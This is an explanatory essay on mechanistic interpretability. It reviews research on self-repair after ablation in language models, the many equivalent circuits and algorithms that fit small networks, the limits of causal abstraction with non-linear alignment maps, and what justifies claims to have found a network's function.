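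A slightly different network gives the same four results. Let a copy x as before, but let b = f(x − a), and let the output be a + b. When x is 1 and the network is intact, a is 1 and b is 0. Removing a raises b to 1, so the output doesn't change. Here b is a backup that becomes active only when a fails. Recordings from b distinguish this network from the previous one, but without the ablations they would suggest that b has nothing to do with the function.

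Single ablations can also overstate how much a unit contributes. If the output were f(a + b − 1), with both units copying x, removing either unit would destroy the output. Each unit would seem responsible for 100% of the output, and their separate effects would add up to 200%.

### Language models that recover from ablation

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the model calculates a score for every possible next token from the final total. This lets researchers measure a component's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is how much its own output adds to a token's score. Its total effect is how much the score falls when researchers ablate the component and let the later layers respond. If later layers build on what the component does, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect.

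McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most layers and prompts in a language model with 7 billion weights. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with the output it gave for a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 such prompts. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 partly compensated by contributing more to the answer. The other attention layers hardly changed. The model's developers hadn't used dropout, a training method that encourages backups by disabling random parts of the network.

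Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the recovery from removing single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the head's contribution. Self-repair occurred across several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and irregular. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

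Some of this recovery happens without any component taking over. Before calculating scores, the model divides the running total by a number S, which is proportional to the total's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If no later component responds, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

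Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in scaling makes up for more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. In one head of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 for 90.66% of the tokens where the head mattered most.

Recovery can also come from components that had been counteracting the ablated one. If one head adds 5 to a score and a later head subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, together they add 3. Removing the first head therefore lowers the score by 3 instead of 5. The formula above counts the difference as self-repair of 2, although the later head has only stopped subtracting.

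*Copy Suppression* (2023) found two heads of this kind in the circuit for identifying indirect objects. They accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed ablation of the name-mover heads. Backup heads, which copy names, contributed by a different mechanism, paying more attention to the right name once the name movers were gone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the backup response grew and copy suppression weakened until it almost disappeared. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the opposition between such heads already exists in the intact model, so at least part of the apparent response to damage is not caused by the damage.

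Some writers on AI safety have described the Hydra effect as multiple realizability, because a behaviour can survive the loss of the layer that normally produces it. The description fits backup heads best, although a backup that copies names in the same way as the head it replaces is more like a second kidney than a different realizer. It doesn't fit rescaling or weaker suppression, because nothing new performs the function.

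### Every circuit in a small network

A large language model has too many components for anyone to test every combination, so Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They looked for explanations either by finding a circuit and then working out what its units compute, or by proposing an algorithm and then looking for the units that carry it out.

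For the circuit search, they ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network, with everything else removed. They found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A single unit can have several interpretations, depending on which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a unit has these activations:

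| Inputs | Activation | 1 means above 0.2 | 1 means above 0.45 | 1 means above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretation | | OR | copy of the first input | AND |

Each later unit can then have several interpretations, so the possibilities multiply. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

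These numbers probably overstate the disagreement between explanations. A working circuit usually still works if we add a unit that does nothing. If five such units are available, the same set of essential units appears in 2⁵ = 32 different circuits. The interpretation test is also lenient, because it checks whether a unit's activity fits a logic gate but not whether changing that activity has the effect the interpretation implies.

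### Swapping internal states between inputs

Causal abstraction provides a stricter test. Under this test, a network carries out an algorithm if changing the network's internal states has the same effects as changing the corresponding steps of the algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the theory for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), and researchers have also applied the approach to weather patterns and human brains.

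Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the intermediate value would be 3 and the answer 6. Given 4, 5 and 7, the intermediate value would be 9. To test this, we can copy the activations of the units that we think hold the intermediate value from the second run into the first. If we are right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If those units actually hold the sum of the last two numbers, it will output 1 + 12 = 13.

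Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. An algorithm's score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Ablation usually shows only that damage makes the output worse, whereas an interchange intervention tests for a specific new output. It can also distinguish between algorithms that give the same output for every input.

Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "OR but not AND" and "either input without the other". Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to test two of them. Both fitted the same network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to the network's units, even after removing non-minimal matches.

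| What they searched for | What counted as success | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | the circuit gives every right answer by itself | 85 |
| Interpretations of a circuit | each unit's activity fits a logic gate | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Algorithms | every swap has the predicted effect | both of the two tested |
| Locations for an algorithm | the same, for different sets of units | 159 across both algorithms |

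They repeated the search with other logic gates, random starts and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of causal matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one causal match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which is consistent with the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

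Larger networks had the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

XOR is an unusually easy test for an algorithm to pass, because it has only four combinations of inputs and two possible answers. A wrong algorithm for adding three numbers would have many more chances to fail. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how many explanations would fit a language model. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

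The results also combine two different problems. If the network contains two separate circuits that can each compute XOR, it is redundant, like the network with two units that copy x. This would be multiple realization if the circuits compute XOR in different ways. But if two algorithms fit the same units, the network may have only one mechanism, which the experiments may be too weak to identify. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence and criteria don't single out one explanation.

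### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The swap test becomes much weaker if researchers can look for an algorithm's steps anywhere in activation space. Intermediate values aren't always confined to particular units, so researchers often use an alignment map. The map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, the researchers swap some of the values there, and the inverse map converts the result back. With a linear map, researchers look for values along particular directions. A non-linear map can bend and rearrange activation space, as long as the change is reversible.

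Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
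4. The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for most models, though they accept that the second and third can fail.

A simplified example shows why such a map can always succeed. Suppose a network adds two numbers below 100 and has a different activation for each of the 10,000 possible pairs. An unrestricted map can treat each activation as a separate entry in a lookup table. It can identify the pair from the activation and assign whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can select an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Because the map itself can supply the algorithm's values, the fit is almost no evidence of how the network adds.

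Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested an algorithm for identifying indirect objects that determines the order in which two names appear, then uses that order to choose a name. With non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, although these models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Pythia-410M began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but with the most complex map, the algorithm fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage.

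### What justifies a restriction

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on Pythia-410M, the fit improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only after full training. This suggests that the fit of a linear map reflects something the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the maps may also learn part of the task.

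Some researchers justify the restriction to linear maps with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features along directions in activation space. Linear maps are the right tool if the hypothesis is true, but a test that assumes it can't provide independent evidence for it. Several studies have also found features that don't seem to be stored this way.

Another reason to favor linear maps is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a linear map recovers only what the network could recover in a single step. A complex map may perform calculations that the network never does. This is a good reason to be suspicious of complex maps, but it doesn't rule them out, because several layers together can use information that no weighted sum reveals.

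Researchers can also test whether a good fit comes from the map rather than the network. One way is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If the algorithm fits equally well there, the score isn't evidence that training produced the algorithm. Another is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and found that it fit poorly on sentences with different names. The map had apparently learned something specific to the original names.

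But restricting the map wouldn't always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of their algorithms to sets of units without first rearranging activation space, and still found 159 matches.

### When circuits are unique

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when a network has only one circuit for a task, using small networks trained on logic tasks with varied designs and training methods. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Simplifying the task left networks with a single causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits, so a network with many working circuits doesn't necessarily have many mechanisms.

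Networks with identical behaviour can also have circuits of different sizes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and reported whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. The study performed interchange interventions on every possible set of hidden units to find the smallest set on which they worked more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These sizes depend partly on the 90% threshold, and a network could cross that threshold during training without any change in accuracy.

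Yavuz carried out a similar search in language models, prompted by a demonstration in which the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a large model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary, using three smaller models and other groups of neurons. The questions had two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, giving the neurons in each subset their activations from a question about the first step alone.

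Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. But the whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest sufficient subsets had one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

These cases aren't necessarily multiple realization. The neurons' effects were close to additive, so different subsets may each just have a large enough total effect to determine the model's answer. As we would expect if so, separate subsets were more common when the model favored the right answer by only a small margin. They occurred in 13 of 15 such cases, compared with 4 of 13 where the margin was larger, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

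Whether a circuit seems unique also depends on the size of its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from large components, such as whole layers, were consistent for a given task but overlapped substantially with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent. The paper concludes that large components are too coarse to isolate a task's mechanism and single neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

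### What a claim to have found a function requires

These results should trouble researchers who think that understanding a network means finding the one correct explanation. After finding a circuit that works, they still have to search for rival circuits and algorithms, and then find an experiment in which the rivals predict different outputs. Choosing the simplest explanation may not be enough. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

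They also have to ablate components in combination, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of components grows. A group of 12 components has 4,096 subsets, and the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit have about 67 million. Testing only pairs is more manageable, since the model's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but it would miss a function with three interchangeable parts.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a more selective search. It removes a set of components already thought to matter and looks for others that become important as a result. In the network with a backup unit, removing unit a would reveal unit b. But the method needs an initial set of components, and ablating units one at a time would not identify one here, because removing either a or b alone doesn't change the output.

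Others accept an explanation if it lets us predict and control what a network does. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation can have rivals as long as we say what it is for and test it under the conditions where we plan to use it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. An explanation may also work on those examples and fail on others, so we need to test it on new inputs. If the aim is to remove a behaviour, we also need to ablate components together, because a backup might restore it.

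Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a step in one mechanism and also have its own mechanism, involving the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose. Someone who claims to have found a function would then need to state the level of description and the purpose, and ideally show how the account fits with accounts at other levels.

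This view explains how a description in terms of attention heads and another in terms of neurons can both be true. It doesn't resolve every conflict that Méloux and colleagues found, because some of the rival algorithms are at the same level. For example, one description might have a network adding its first two numbers before the third, and another might have it adding the last two before the first. Both can be right only if the network does both. To find out, researchers would still have to swap the relevant states and see which answers the network gives.
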